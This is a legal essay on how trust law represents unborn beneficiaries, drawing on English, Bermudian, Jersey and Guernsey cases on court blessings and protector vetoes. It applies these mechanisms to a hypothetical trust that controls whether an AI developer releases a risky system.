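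On these numbers, the main conflict is between people who expect to die within ten years and everyone else, not between the living and the unborn. Even a 70-year-old with fifteen years left does slightly better by waiting (20 years against 19.6). Most living adults would therefore share the unborn's interest in waiting, which is a more hopeful result than the one in Helen's family.

Parents are less useful here than in a family trust, because many of those who could act under section 303 are small children today or have not been born. A woman who has a baby at thirty in 2060, for example, will herself be born in 2030. The better candidate is a stranger acting under section 304, such as a healthy 20-year-old with no connection to the developer.

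The 20-year-old would qualify as a stand-in only on the ten-year delay. If the risk were 0.1% and took seventy years to remove, she would be dead before the safe version arrived, so she would prefer release (69.9 years against 65). The person born in 2060 would be 36 by then and would still rather wait (85 years against 84.9). A court should therefore refuse the 20-year-old as a stand-in on the seventy-year delay, even if it had accepted her on the ten-year one, much as the official comment separates approving accounts from ending a trust.

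Suppose, with the original figures, that she owns shares in the developer that will gain £200,000 if it releases the system now, and that she would accept £50,000 for each expected year of life she gives up. She loses 1.4 years from release, which she values at £70,000, but the 98% chance of the gain is worth £196,000, so she is £126,000 better off. She can no longer stand in for the person born in 2060, who loses 1.7 years and owns nothing.

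A gain of £20,000 would be harder to classify, because it would not change which option she prefers. In Illinois, the test would be whether the conflict was material. California's section requires that there be no conflict, and a strict reading might exclude anyone whose pension fund holds the developer's shares, including many people who would have done the job well.

The timing of the harm matters too. If the 2% risk were of a disaster in 2090 rather than now, today's 20-year-old would lose only the last six years of her life. Her expected loss would fall to about six weeks, compared with more than a year for someone born in 2060. The two would still formally agree, but a small pay rise from early release could change the 20-year-old's mind.

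The 20-year-old may also have a grandmother like the 80-year-old in the table, who gains 4.74 years from release. If the 20-year-old values each of those years at even a third of one of her own, she would rather release the system. A court can check her shareholdings, but it would find it hard to treat affection for a relative as a conflict of interest.

The developer could also get around the problem by choosing the stand-in itself, because section 304 does not require anyone to appoint one. It could look for a healthy 20-year-old who owns no shares, has no elderly relatives and sincerely believes the risk is zero. Judged by the real 2% risk, her interest is the same as that of people born in 2060. But by her own estimate she gets 70 years either way, so she might see no point in delay and sign a consent. She would not be hostile to anybody, so her mistake would bind the unborn under the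 Restatement's standard.

Iowa's test would let a court find that her representation was inadequate, but any check on the stand-in would have to come before the release, because a later review could do nothing about a risk of this kind. If the disaster happened, nobody would be left to ask for a review, and if it didn't, the people born in 2060 would live their 85 years and have no loss to claim.

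Limiting what a stand-in can do would also help. If any qualified young person could object to the release, but none could consent to it for the unborn, the developer would gain nothing by finding one who was optimistic about it. The drawback is that any one of them who opposed the release could take the developer to court.

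## Sofer and Longleat: English courts approving decisions that cost the unborn

In England, a judge can agree to a change in a trust on behalf of the unborn. Unlike a relative standing in for them, the judge has nothing to gain from the change, and normally has to find that it benefits the unborn. But trustees can also ask a judge to approve a decision that the trust deed already allows them to make. In those cases the judge does not have to find any benefit to the unborn, and in 2023 a judge approved a plan that left them with nothing.

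### Chapman v Chapman and the 1958 Act

Sir Robert and Lady Chapman set up trusts in 1944 and 1950, mainly for their grandchildren. By 1952 the three funds held about £77,000. Because of the deeds' provisions for the children's maintenance, the family expected to pay nearly £30,000 in estate duty when the couple died. The adults all agreed to remove those provisions. The three living grandchildren were too young to agree and others might be born, so the trustees asked a court to agree for them.

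The Chapmans lost in the House of Lords in *Chapman v Chapman* (1954). The Lord Chancellor held that a court's job is to carry out a trust, and that it may not rewrite one because a child would be better off. He found only four exceptions: a court could change the form of a child's property (for example, from land to money), spend income on the child's upkeep, authorise an emergency step to save the property, or approve the settlement of a genuine dispute. The Chapmans had no dispute to settle. Nobody opposed them, so the Court of Appeal had asked for a barrister to attend on the Attorney General's behalf and argue the other side.

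As in Anna Hatch's trust, the possibility of another birth was enough to block a change that every living adult wanted. F. P. Crowder, the MP who introduced a bill to remove this obstacle, gave the reasons for it in a debate recorded in Hansard's *HC Deb 06 December 1957 vol 579 cc768-807* (1957). If all the beneficiaries were adults, they could rearrange a trust to save tax. A divorce court could do the same for a couple's children, so a child whose parents stayed together was worse off. Old deeds also stopped trustees from investing sensibly or helping a young couple to buy a house. Crowder admitted that the bill would cost the Revenue money, but he thought one of the judges in *Chapman* had exaggerated in warning of a "most undignified game of chess", in which families would alter their trusts and Parliament would alter the taxes in reply.

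Under the resulting *Variation of Trusts Act 1958*, a judge can consent to a change in a trust on someone's behalf only if the change benefits that person. The only exception is for people who might receive something from a protective trust, which is designed to keep money out of a spendthrift's hands.

The requirement can make a judge carefully consider people who are very unlikely to be born. In *Swan & Ors v Gibbs & Ors* (Teverson, 2020), James Cayzer-Colvin, aged 55, and his two adult daughters wanted to keep family shares in trust for another 125 years instead of eventually owning them outright. Most unborn descendants would gain, because more property would stay in the trusts. But James's elder daughter would turn 25 four and a half months after the judgment, and any child he had before then would lose the chance to own part of one fund outright.

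Teverson assumed that the child would be born and still found a benefit, partly because the change would keep other, larger holdings in trust, and partly because the sisters had willingly accepted the same loss. This was a generous reading of "benefit", but he still had to explain why the child would be better off.

### A lawful decision that leaves the unborn with nothing

Trustees do not need the 1958 Act when their deed already gives them the power they want to use. They may still want a judge's approval, which lawyers call a blessing, before a momentous decision such as selling a family estate or a controlling stake in a company.

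The leading case is *Public Trustee v Cooper*, reported in 2001. Snowden (2023) recounts in *Denaxe Limited v Cooper and another* that the trustees held a large block of a company's shares for its employees and wanted to accept an offer for the shares. Some employees objected because they worried about the company's future. The judge asked whether the trustees had really formed the opinion they claimed, whether reasonable trustees could have formed it, and whether a conflict of interest had tainted it. He approved the sale without having to decide whether he would have sold the shares himself.

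Matthews (2024), in *SwissIndependent Trustees SA v Robert Sofer & Ors*, applied this test to the trusts of Hyman Sofer, who died in 2016. His son had no children. His daughter had three adult children and, by 2019, nine young grandchildren. The trustee had already paid out most of the money, and about 7.5 million Australian dollars remained. The trustee had intended to pay this to the adults by the end of 2026, but now proposed to pay it at once and close the trusts, leaving nothing for the children and the unborn. Some of the adults needed the money, and the trusts were expensive to run and had led to lawsuits.

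They had no fixed share to lose. The deeds let the trustee decide whether to give them anything, and it had decided not to. Their representative, Matthew Shayle, gave the judge a confidential opinion from his barrister on the plan's advantages and disadvantages for them. The plan would end any chance of their benefiting from the trusts, but their parents and grandmother would be richer and apparently intended to pass the wealth down. Shayle neither supported nor opposed the plan, because there were "unlikely to be lawful grounds" for opposing it.

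The judge noted that depending on independent trustees is different from depending on one's own parents, but he gave his blessing. He said he was not deciding whether the plan benefited the children and the unborn, which the 1958 Act would have required him to do. He announced the decision in October 2023 and published his reasons the following June. He wrote them so that the people who had lost out could later read why the court had allowed the trustee "in effect to eliminate their interests".

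Shayle was probably right about the law. He could show that the plan was bad for his clients, but he needed to show that no reasonable trustee would have adopted it. The loss was also small in practice, since the adults were due to get the money within about three years anyway, though the test would have been the same for a large loss.

The test therefore depends heavily on how the settlor wrote the deed. In the £10 million example, Helen's grandchildren have a fixed right to the capital. If her trustees wanted to give it to Helen instead, they would need approval under the 1958 Act, and a judge would have to find that the grandchildren benefited. If the deed had let the trustees divide the capital among Helen and her descendants as they saw fit, their decision would only have had to be honest, reasonable and free of any conflict of interest.

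### Why trustees need an opponent

Until 2023, most lawyers assumed that trustees could not be sued over a decision the court had blessed. The Court of Appeal rejected that assumption in a case about Blackpool Football Club.

Denaxe, a company controlled by Owen Oyston, owned most of the club and its stadium. A judge ordered Denaxe and Oyston to buy out another shareholder for £31.27 million, and they paid less than a third of it. The judge then appointed receivers to sell the club and its property, and in June 2019 he approved a sale to Simon Sadler, who had offered £8.2 million. Denaxe later sued the receivers for negligence, arguing that they should have tried to sell the property separately. Another judge threw out the claim because the court's approval of the sale had made the receivers immune.

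Snowden found that English law has no separate doctrine of immunity, so trustees and receivers have to rely on two ordinary rules about repeated litigation. Under issue estoppel, someone who took part in a case, or had a representative in it, cannot reopen an issue the court decided. The rule against abuse of process can also stop people from raising in a second case what they should have raised in the first. Denaxe still lost under this rule because it had already had its opportunity to object, according to Taylor Wessing's *English court approval does not confer officeholders with total immunity* (2023).

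The protection is therefore narrower than trustees had thought. A judge who decides only that the trustees were honest and rational has not decided whether they were careful. Snowden endorsed another judge's remark that the court is not "a sanctuary or bomb shelter". The barrister Cathro warns in *Immunity for Blackpool FC* (2023) that trustees with a blessing may still face a negligence claim over the same transaction.

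The protection also depends on who was in court. Trustees can advertise a hearing, and a living beneficiary who knew about it and stayed away may struggle to complain later. Unborn beneficiaries cannot be notified, so trustees who want protection from their claims need a judge to appoint someone to represent them.

In *John Michael Wythe & Ors v Andrea Zavos*, Fancourt (2024) approved a plan to move about £735 million of the Portman family's trust assets into a single company. Zavos represented Viscount Portman's unborn descendants. The trustees paid for her to take professional advice and let her see the advice they had received. She asked why they did not diversify, and accepted that their reasons for keeping the estate together were rational.

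The trustees did not consult living relatives with very small interests or arrange for anyone to represent them as a group. They thought the cost would be disproportionate, and accepted that these relatives might be less well protected as a result. Some of them had interests much like those of the unborn, so Zavos's work may have helped them too. But they had no lawyer of their own, unlike the unborn, who had one because they might one day have had a large claim.

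### The Longleat trustees look for an opponent

The Marquess of Bath and his wife have two sons. Both are the couple's genetic children, but an American surrogate gave birth to the younger, Henry. The family's Longleat trusts define words such as "son" by the law before 1970, and lawyers advised the trustees that Henry might not count as a son under that law. The trustees had a power to use capital for the Marquess's benefit, and they proposed to use that power to let him add Henry and Henry's descendants to the people who might inherit.

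This could harm Henry's brother John, any future legitimate children of Lord Bath and a large class of more distant relatives, some of them unborn. After *Denaxe*, the trustees needed somebody to represent these people. Matthews (2026), in *Albemarle John Cator & Ors v Ceawlin Henry Lazlo Thynn*, explains why no family member was suitable. The parents could hardly argue against including their own son, Lord Bath's elder sister was "in a difficult position", and the next closest adults were distant relatives. The trustees therefore proposed Caroline Miller, a solicitor and partner at Wedlake Bell. The judge appointed her in January 2026 after satisfying himself that she was independent and suitably qualified.

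The trustees had thus proposed their own opponent. They had a reason to choose a capable one, because a weak opponent might have exposed them to a later argument that the absent relatives had never had a fair hearing. But the arrangement still relies heavily on the judge to check that the opponent is independent.

Matthews used the February judgment to criticise *Denaxe*. Trustees have sought the court's protection since at least 1675, and a statute of 1859 let them do so by a simple petition, sometimes with no opponent. He had "looked in vain" for any suggestion before 2023 that their protection depended on issue estoppel. It had depended on whether the court heard all sides, and the trustees could sometimes present the other side themselves. In return, they had to tell the court everything relevant.

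He expected the new approach to cause delay and expense. He thought some trustees might not seek approval for decisions that could not wait for a hearing, and might then not make them at all. Approvals that trustees had already obtained without an opponent might also not protect them.

Most important for the unborn, Matthews found it difficult to see why trustees would still have to volunteer all the information they hold if an approval hearing is now a contest between two parties, since each can be expected to look after itself and ask for the documents it wants. Fancourt had said in the Portman case that trustees must, so the law is unsettled. If Matthews is right, what the court learns about a decision may depend on how persistent the representative is.

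The full hearing took place in April, and Matthews (2026) gave judgment in May. Miller's barrister, Alexander Learmonth, argued that the plan was really for Henry's benefit and that Lord Bath would gain nothing material from it. Nobody had suggested that Lord Bath was too poor to provide for Henry himself, and any money would probably reach Henry only after his father's death.

*X v A*, reported in 2006, gave this argument some support. The judge had refused to approve a plan to release substantial capital to a settlor's wife so that she could give it away, mostly to charity. Two of the couple's children, who stood to inherit the capital, were unhappy about the plan. The judge could not see how it would improve the wife's own material position.

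Learmonth also argued that the trustees had an improper purpose, since the family's deeds had for decades been deliberately drafted to confine the trusts to legitimate descendants. Finally, he complained that there was "next-to-no evidence" of how the trustees had reached their decision. Only one of the three trustees had given a statement, and they had disclosed no minutes or correspondence.

The judge rejected all of this and approved the plan. Lord Bath would benefit materially because he would need to set aside less of his own money for Henry. He would also benefit morally by meeting his obligation to Henry and avoiding unfairness between the brothers. If that was a real benefit to Lord Bath, the trustees' purpose was proper. The judge agreed that the evidence "could have been fuller", but he believed the trustee's statement, which nobody had challenged in cross-examination, and saw no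 need for the documents behind it.

He also recorded that Miller had not asked the trustees for any further documents after she joined the case. She may have had good reasons, since the trustees were keeping their main legal advice confidential and their motive, fairness between two brothers, was easy to understand without minutes. But it is hard to base an argument on missing documents without having asked for them, and if Matthews is right about *Denaxe*, nobody else in the case was responsible for asking.

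### What the unborn give up

Until Miller joined the case, the absent relatives had nobody to speak for them, but they kept any claim they might have against the trustees. Miller's involvement gave them a barrister who, in the judge's view, said everything that could properly be said for them. It also prevented them from reopening the issues the judge decided, which was largely why the trustees had asked for a representative.

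Whether the exchange is good depends on what the lost claim was worth. Suppose Helen's trustees ask the court to bless buying the wasting asset, which would cost her grandchildren £9.42 million, and that without a hearing the grandchildren would have a one-in-five chance of recovering that money in a later lawsuit. If a representative's appearance ends the later claim, it helps them only if she has a better than one-in-five chance of stopping the purchase. She might well have that here, because the figures are so lopsided and the trustees have a duty to be even-handed. Shayle's chances in *Sofer* must have been far lower.

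A representative can also try to limit what her clients lose. Snowden discusses a case in which a judge approved a transfer of Russian securities by a company's administrators but expressly left open whether they could have got a better price. A representative who expects the court to approve a decision against her clients' interests could ask for a similar statement, so that they can still sue if the trustees turn out to have been careless.

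### Asking a court to bless an AI release

Suppose Parliament lets trustees hold a controlling stake in an AI developer for the benefit of everyone, living and unborn, and the trust deed allows them to approve releases as they think fit. They want to release the system from the earlier example, which offers a life-extending treatment but has a 2% risk of killing everyone, instead of waiting ten years for a safe version. The trustees ask the court to bless the decision, and the judge appoints a representative for people born in 2060.

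Release would reduce her clients' life expectancy from 85 years to 83.3. Under the test in the 1958 Act, a judge could not consent for them unless some other benefit made up for the 1.7 years. In a blessing, that loss is only one argument against the decision. The trustees could reply that today's 80-year-olds would gain 4.74 years each, and that trustees for everyone may take that gain into account.

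A judge might still hold that no reasonable trustee would accept a 2% chance of killing all the beneficiaries. But the trustees would probably dispute that figure with an expert report that put the risk much lower, say at 0.01%, which would shorten the expected life of someone born in 2060 by about three days. The case would then depend on whether the report was right, and an application for a blessing is poorly suited to settling that. Snowden quotes an earlier ruling that trustees selling a building did not have to second-guess the experts they had hired, and that trustees seeking approval are not asking the court to find facts.

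The representative would therefore need to ask for the developer's test results and for experts of her own. She could also ask for a full trial of the disputed facts, with cross-examination, which the court has power to order. Snowden expected judges to be very wary of deciding whether trustees had taken proper care without that kind of evidence.

She might do better on conflicts of interest. The Portman trustees owed duties to several groups with different interests, but they had no personal stake in the outcome, and the judge was satisfied that they had managed the conflict with independent advice. Trustees who owned shares in the AI developer would have a personal stake, so they would have to justify much more to the court.

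The person who writes the deed could help her more than any of this. If the deed prohibited any release with more than a 1% risk of human extinction, the trustees could not lift the limit just by making a reasonable decision. They would need a judge to consent for the unborn, which would require showing that the unborn would benefit. The deed would also have to deny the trustees any power to amend the limit themselves. The trustee in *Sofer* rewrote parts of its deeds in 2015 under powers already in them, though it needed a protector's consent.

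How much clients could lose by having a representative depends on the kind of harm. If a release killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue, so the clients would lose nothing of value by having one. But if a release allowed a small group to gain lasting control of the economy, people in 2060 might have a strong claim backed by decades of evidence, and they could lose it because somebody had argued their case in 2026 with very little evidence.

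An AI developer might also be unwilling to wait for a hearing. The Portman trustees spent about two and a half years preparing their plan, and even the simpler Longleat case took almost three months from Miller's appointment to the full hearing. A developer that expected a competitor to release a similar system within weeks might prefer to go ahead and risk a lawsuit.

An AI steward would have even less reason to apply if nobody could sue it on behalf of future generations. Trustees accept the delay and expense of applying because their beneficiaries might otherwise sue them. A steward that faced no such claim would gain no legal protection by bringing a representative of future generations to court. The English procedure would help those generations only if the law first gave them a claim that the steward wanted to settle in advance.

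## The X Trusts: a protector's power to refuse consent

In *Sofer*, Matthew Shayle could tell the judge what the unborn stood to lose, but he had no power to keep the money in the trusts. A protector whose consent the trustees need can keep it there by refusing to sign. In March 2026 the Privy Council, the London court that hears final appeals from Bermuda, decided how freely a protector may use this veto when the trust deed does not specify.

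Protectors became common in the mid to late 1980s, in trusts that families set up abroad in places such as Bermuda and Jersey. The trustee there was usually a local company that had never met the family, whereas a settlor at home could choose trustees who knew them. Briggs and Richards, who wrote the Privy Council's judgment, explain that settlors wanted somebody closer to the family to keep a check on the offshore trustee. Besides vetoing payments of capital, a protector may be able to replace the trustees, add or exclude beneficiaries, or control what information beneficiaries receive.

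Unlike a guardian ad litem, whose job ends with the lawsuit, a protector stays in office and can stop a plan before it reaches a court. But she usually owes her duties to all the beneficiaries together, not just the unborn, so she may decide in good faith that the living should have the money.

### A division worth billions

The X Trusts, which the courts call by that name to protect the family's privacy, date from the 1950s. They hold assets worth billions of pounds, including a large stake in a company that Mr X founded. The main beneficiaries are two branches of his family, A's and B's. After Bermudian companies replaced many of the English trustees in 1989 and 1990, the family and its advisers planned a scheme called Operation Protector, under which two Jersey companies became protectors. The trustees needed the protectors' written consent to pay out capital, or to sell or vote shares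 in the family company.

In 2017 the trustees proposed to divide everything between the branches, starting from two thirds for A's branch and one third for B's. The protectors thought this unfair. They also could not tell whether the division would be revocable, and they worried that the company shares would lose value if the branches disagreed on how to vote and sell them. In October 2020 a Bermuda court approved the preliminary plan in principle as a proper use of the trustees' powers. The protectors were still inclined to refuse consent, so the trustees asked the court on what grounds the protectors could do so.

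The A branch argued for the narrow role, in which a protector checks only whether a reasonable and properly informed body of trustees could have made the decision, and must consent if so. The B branch argued for the wider role, in which the protector judges the merits and may refuse a lawful plan. Suppose the deed of Helen's £10 million fund let the trustees give her capital, and they proposed to give her £3 million for a house. A protector who thought this too hard on her grandchildren could refuse in the wider role, but in the narrow role he would have to consent unless the trustees had acted irrationally or improperly.

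### Why two Bermuda courts chose the narrow role

Justice Kawaley, who heard the case first, admitted in 2021 that the wording seemed to favour the wider role. He chose the narrower role because the deeds gave only the trustees the power to deal with the property. He also feared that trustees and protectors who disagreed on the merits would reach a deadlock, whereas a court could quickly settle a dispute about lawfulness.

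A court can already check lawfulness, so it is not obvious what a protector limited to that role adds. According to Cooper (2021), in *Protectors Powers The Siren Song of the Narrower View*, Kawaley accepted that such a protector gives beneficiaries a cheaper and quicker check than a hearing. Kawaley also thought a protector could pass messages between a family and its distant trustees.

Bermuda's Court of Appeal agreed with him in 2023. Justice Gloster saw the protector as a watchdog, and thought that a protector who could veto on the merits would become the real decision-maker. Her judgment gives two examples. In one, the trustees want to pay capital to M, but the protectors refuse because they think N should have some too, and neither gets anything. In the other, the trustees want to pay for a young woman's university education, but the protectors refuse because the settlor had insisted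 that it would be a waste of time and that she should have no capital until she married.

The second example is a stronger reason to doubt that a veto will protect young beneficiaries. A protector chosen for being close to the settlor may give the settlor's old opinions more weight than a beneficiary's needs.

### Piedmont

About three weeks after Kawaley's ruling, Sir Michael Birt reached the opposite conclusion in Jersey's Royal Court. The *Piedmont* case concerned two family trusts worth about $42 million. In 2019 the protector, a professional company, rejected the trustees' plan for dividing the money. It accepted a revised plan in 2021, and the trustees asked the court to approve it. Six adult grandchildren objected, arguing that the protector had been wrong to reject the first plan because its role was only to check that the plan was lawful.

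Birt thought that a settlor who appoints a trusted friend as protector must want the friend's judgement, since a settlor who only wanted a legal check would choose a lawyer. If the trustees decided to give a large sum to a very young grandchild, their decision would probably be rational, so a protector with the narrow role would be "helpless" to stop it, however unwise he thought it.

He also set limits on the wider role. The protector is not a second trustee. He may not insist on the plan he would have chosen himself, and he should sometimes consent to one he thinks is only second best. But he may explain his worries, and the trustees may change the plan to meet them, as happened here.

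The wider role did not make this protector an advocate for the unborn. According to the law report in WTLR (2022), the unborn had their own representative in court, as did the one grandchild who was still a minor. The protector consented to the revised plan, which paid out both trusts entirely to living people, and Birt approved it.

### What silence in a deed means

The Privy Council unanimously reversed the Bermuda courts. Briggs and Richards thought it a mistake to assume that every settlor had one of two ready-made roles in mind for the protector. The deeds required the trustees to get consent but did not set out how the protectors should decide whether to give it. The judges therefore asked what limits, if any, the deeds and the general law placed on the protectors.

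A requirement for consent ordinarily places very few limits on the person whose consent is needed. If a lease requires the landlord's consent for a tenant to keep a pet, the landlord may refuse without a good reason, unless the lease or a statute limits that power. Skilled lawyers drafted the X deeds, so if the deeds don't limit the protectors' power to refuse, the settlors most likely trusted the protectors' good sense.

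These protectors were less free than a landlord because they were fiduciaries, whom the law requires to put others' interests before their own. They could not profit from their position or act with a conflict of interest. They also had to use the veto for its proper purpose, so they could not refuse consent to one plan to get their way on a matter outside their role. As paid professionals, they would probably owe a duty of care too. The judges called the fiduciary limits "formidable", but a protector can respect all of them and still refuse a lawful plan on its merits.

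The A branch's barrister, Brian Green, argued that beneficiaries are entitled only to lawful conduct from their trustees, so a protector who insists on more gives them something they have no right to. The judges replied that beneficiaries are entitled to whatever the whole arrangement provides, including the protector's judgement if the settlor provided for it. This matters for unborn beneficiaries like those in *Sofer*, who had almost no legal ground for opposing a reasonable decision, because a protector would not have needed such a ground to refuse consent.

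Other clauses in the deeds supported the same conclusion. The protectors could give up their veto permanently, which would be odd if their job was to guard against unlawful conduct. The deeds also required their consent for only a few important decisions, whereas a settlor worried about unlawful conduct would presumably have wanted a check on every decision.

The ruling settles only the protector's default role, and a settlor can still write a different one into the deed. Ogier, an offshore law firm, expects the ruling to be persuasive in other leading trust jurisdictions.

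### Deadlock and duplication

The X Trusts are good evidence that deadlock is a real problem. Almost nine years after the trustees first made proposals, the courts had decided what the protectors could consider but not whether the division was fair. Briggs and Richards accepted that some disagreements would never be resolved, but said that a settlor who requires consent has chosen to run this risk, since the veto is meant to stop major transactions that the protector thinks are wrong. They added that both sides have a duty to look for common ground. *Piedmont* shows that this can work, because the protector's first refusal led to a plan it could accept.

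The harm from a deadlock depends on what happens while it lasts. While the X family argued, the undivided capital stayed in trust, where people born later might still benefit from it, so the delay mainly harmed the living beneficiaries.

Both the wide and narrow roles can be criticised as duplication. A wide protector reconsiders the same questions as the trustees, and Birt pointed out that a narrow one does what a court would do anyway. Briggs and Richards dismissed the worry about cost partly because nobody had produced evidence of how wide protectors work in practice, and partly because any extra expense would be small for trusts of this size. Neither reason would reassure a family with a £500,000 trust. A protector's second opinion is worth paying for when the protector knows something the trustees do not, or cares about a beneficiary they may overlook.

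A court may also be able to override a protector's veto. In the *Summit Services* case in 2024, a protector refused to let trustees split assets equally among three branches of a family. Jersey's Royal Court approved the split but declined to order the protector to consent. Holland and Walton report, however, that the court said it could overturn an irrational refusal, and could even direct a protector who had acted properly if that was needed to break a deadlock. Birt had left open in *Piedmont* whether a court could direct a protector in that situation, and the Privy Council did not decide the question.

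### Three clauses for an AI steward

Suppose again that trustees control an AI developer for the benefit of everyone, living and unborn. They must approve each release, and they want to release the life-extending system now instead of waiting ten years for a safe version. A respectable expert report puts the risk of killing everyone at 0.01%. Another, which the protector commissioned, puts it at 2%. The release is lawful, but the protector thinks it is too risky for later generations.

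The person drafting the deed could have given her any of these powers.

An open clause:

> The trustees shall not approve the release of a system without the protector's prior written consent.

A lawfulness clause:

> The trustees shall not approve the release of a system without the protector's prior written consent. The protector shall consent if a reasonable and properly informed body of trustees could approve the release.

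A reasonableness clause:

> The trustees shall not approve the release of a system without the protector's prior written consent, which the protector shall not unreasonably withhold.

The table shows how a court would probably treat her refusal in four situations, if it followed the Privy Council.

| Why the protector refuses | Open clause | Lawfulness clause | Reasonableness clause |
|---|---|---|---|
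| She believes the 2% report | Valid | Invalid | Valid, but she may have to defend it in court |
| She accepts the 0.01% figure and still thinks the risk too high | Probably valid | Invalid | Doubtful |
| The trustees ignored a failed safety test | Valid | Valid if the test was important | Valid |
| She wants the trustees to change the developer's unrelated charitable donations | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid |

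Under the lawfulness clause, the protector is in much the same position as the representative at a court hearing. Trustees who follow a respectable report are probably acting reasonably, so she has to consent even if she is sure the report is wrong.

The open clause and the reasonableness clause differ less than they seem to, because even an open power has to be exercised rationally, as the B branch's own barrister accepted in Bermuda. But they could lead to different results when the risk is small. At 0.01%, a judge deciding whether a refusal was reasonable might well weigh the three days of expected life lost by someone born in 2060 against the five years or so gained by today's 80-year-old. Under the open clause, the protector could answer that human extinction is a special kind of loss, and her refusal could stand even if the judge disagreed.

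A developer's founders might still refuse to sign an open clause, since it gives one person the power to stop their main business. They would be more likely to accept the reasonableness clause, but the trustees could then challenge every refusal, and a protector without money for lawyers might give in.

Whichever clause the drafter chooses, the deed should state whom the veto is meant to protect. This protector owes duties to everyone, including the 80-year-olds, and she could honestly conclude that their five years matter more. Briggs and Richards say that a fiduciary's duties depend on the job she has agreed to do. If the deed said that the veto exists to protect people born after 2050 from irreversible harm, she could put them first without being disloyal to anyone, but she could not properly use the veto to get today's customers a better price.

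She would also need to see the evidence. Birt held that the *Piedmont* trustees had been wrong to withhold their reasons for the first plan. Appleby's *In pursuit of protection* explains that he applied the principles that govern which documents an incoming trustee receives. Access to the trustees' documents might not be enough here, because the developer may never have given the trustees its safety tests. The deed could require the trustees to obtain those tests and to pay for experts she chooses.

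The protector could also use her veto to get a court hearing. Mishcon de Reya's *A blessing and a curse?* (2026) predicts that protectors will consent to momentous decisions only if the trustees ask a court for approval. For an AI release, that could bring in a judge and a separate representative for the unborn, but the court's approval might prevent later claims.

### Ways around the veto

Some of the clauses that helped the protectors win in the Privy Council would be dangerous in an AI steward's deed. The X protectors can permanently give up their veto by signing a document. A protector for future generations who came under pressure from the developer could do the same, and people not yet born would lose the protection of the veto.

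If the X Trusts have no protector, no consent is needed until someone fills the post, so a developer in a hurry would benefit from the protector's resignation. The deed could instead forbid any release while the post is vacant, but this would give opponents of any release a reason to keep it empty.

The X deeds also require joint protectors to act unanimously, and if they disagree, the trustees need only listen to their views before going ahead. Appointing a second protector can therefore weaken the veto, so trustees facing a stubborn protector would want a more agreeable one appointed alongside her. In the X Trusts the protectors normally choose additional protectors, but the trustees can do so if the protectors do not. An AI steward should have no part in choosing protectors, and one protector's objection should be enough to stop a release.

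A veto also works only on decisions that come to the protector. The X protectors control how the trustees vote their shares in the family company, but they cannot veto everything its managers do. If an AI developer's managers could release a system without asking the trustees, the protector could not veto the release. Nor could she use a veto to make the developer fix poor security or withdraw a system already in use. In an earlier English case that Gloster quotes, the judge provisionally accepted that protectors with similar powers had no general duty to supervise the trustees and could go to court only about their own powers. A protector who is meant to do more would need wider powers or duties under the deed.

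### Removing a protector, or suing one

Courts in Jersey and Guernsey can remove a protector who is harming the trust, even if she has not been dishonest. This power is a risk for anyone relying on her to protect the unborn, because only living people can complain about her.

In the *Billevese Trust* case in Guernsey in 2025, the complaint came from the only living discretionary beneficiary, a woman whom the trustee could choose to pay. She and the trustee wanted new investment managers. Some of the protectors resisted, and she asked them to resign. They replied that resigning would not be in the interests of the "discretionary beneficiaries". Mondaq suggests they meant the children and remoter descendants she might one day have. The court found that relations had broken down irretrievably and removed the protectors, treating the trust as being for her benefit.

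The protectors were poorly placed to represent the unborn because they had a financial interest in the existing managers, according to Walkers' *Removal Of A Protector* (2025). But the court said that the breakdown in their relations with the beneficiaries would have been enough to justify removing them. A protector who blocked a popular AI release for the sake of people born in 2060 could expect her relations with living beneficiaries to break down too. If a court judged her by the welfare of the beneficiaries who had complained, she might be removed for blocking the release.

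Guernsey's courts do not remove protectors lightly, and a judge could appoint someone to speak for the unborn before deciding. It would be safer to deal with removal in the deed, as Appleby's *Royal Court of Guernsey adopts Jersey's approach for removal of a protector* recommends for trusts generally. The deed could allow removal for dishonesty, incapacity or a conflict of interest, and expressly rule out removal for refusing consent or for the resulting quarrel. It should give the decision to somebody other than the trustees. They may be too hostile to the protector, or too timid because a protector often has the power to replace them, as Mondaq's *When must a trustee apply to remove a protector* points out.

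A protector can also fail in the opposite way, by consenting to everything. If the protector of a family trust was disloyal or careless, the unborn could sue her once they were born, or a guardian ad litem might sue for them earlier. They would have no claim merely for a bad judgement, and the deed may protect her even from some otherwise valid claims. In 2013 the Bermuda courts considered a deed which stated that the protector owed no fiduciary duties and was liable only for fraud or dishonesty. The court still required him to use his power over information in the beneficiaries' interests.

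As with a stand-in's consent, any challenge would have to come before the release. The deed could require the protector to publish her reasons for consenting thirty days in advance, and let a named outsider ask a court to suspend the consent during that time. The outsider would need the right to see the evidence and the money to pay for the case. Without such an outsider, nobody would have both the motive and the right to sue the protector on whom the unborn depend.

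## Asbestos bankruptcies: a representative for people who do not yet know they are injured

In the earlier example, Helen's five nieces and nephews were alive but did not know which of them would outlive her and inherit. Millions of Americans who had breathed in asbestos dust at work in the 1960s were in a similar position twenty years later. They could hire lawyers, but they had little to sue for unless they fell ill, and nobody knew which of them would.

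Mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes in the lining of the lungs or abdomen, typically appears decades after exposure. The trusts that compensate its victims require at least ten years between first exposure and diagnosis, according to Bates White, an economic consultancy. The asbestos companies had limited money, and people who were already ill were suing for it.

The Johns-Manville Corporation, once the dominant American asbestos producer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982. Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code lets a company keep trading while it agrees a plan with its creditors, but the plan normally affects only people who already have claims. Krause (2022) explains in *In re Imerys Talc America, Inc* that a plan that ignored future victims would have failed to provide for them and been little use to the company, which would still have faced their lawsuits. Manville's plan therefore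 set up a trust to pay present and future victims, and the court barred all of them from suing the company. The judge also appointed someone to represent the future victims in the negotiations.

### What the Manville trust paid

In 1986 the company told its creditors to expect between 83,000 and 100,000 claims over the trust's life, and said the trust should have enough money to pay them all in full. The trust opened in 1988 and received more than 100,000 claims within a year. A court found in 1990 that the money would not last, and the trust stopped nearly all payments until 1995, when judges approved a plan that paid everyone the same percentage of their claim's value.

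The trust's chief financial officer gave the Senate the figures up to 2005 (Lederer, *Recent Developments in Assessing Future Asbestos Claims Under the FAIR Act*, 2005). The most recent figure below comes from Mesothelioma Hope's *Johns Manville*, a page that encourages patients to contact lawyers, so it deserves less confidence.

| Period | Share of a claim's value that the trust paid |
|---|---|
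| 1988 to 1990 | 100% |
| 1990 to 1995 | Payments frozen, except for extreme hardship |
| 1995 to 2000 | 10% |
| Claims filed after about October 2000 | 5% |
| Around 2024 | 5.1% |

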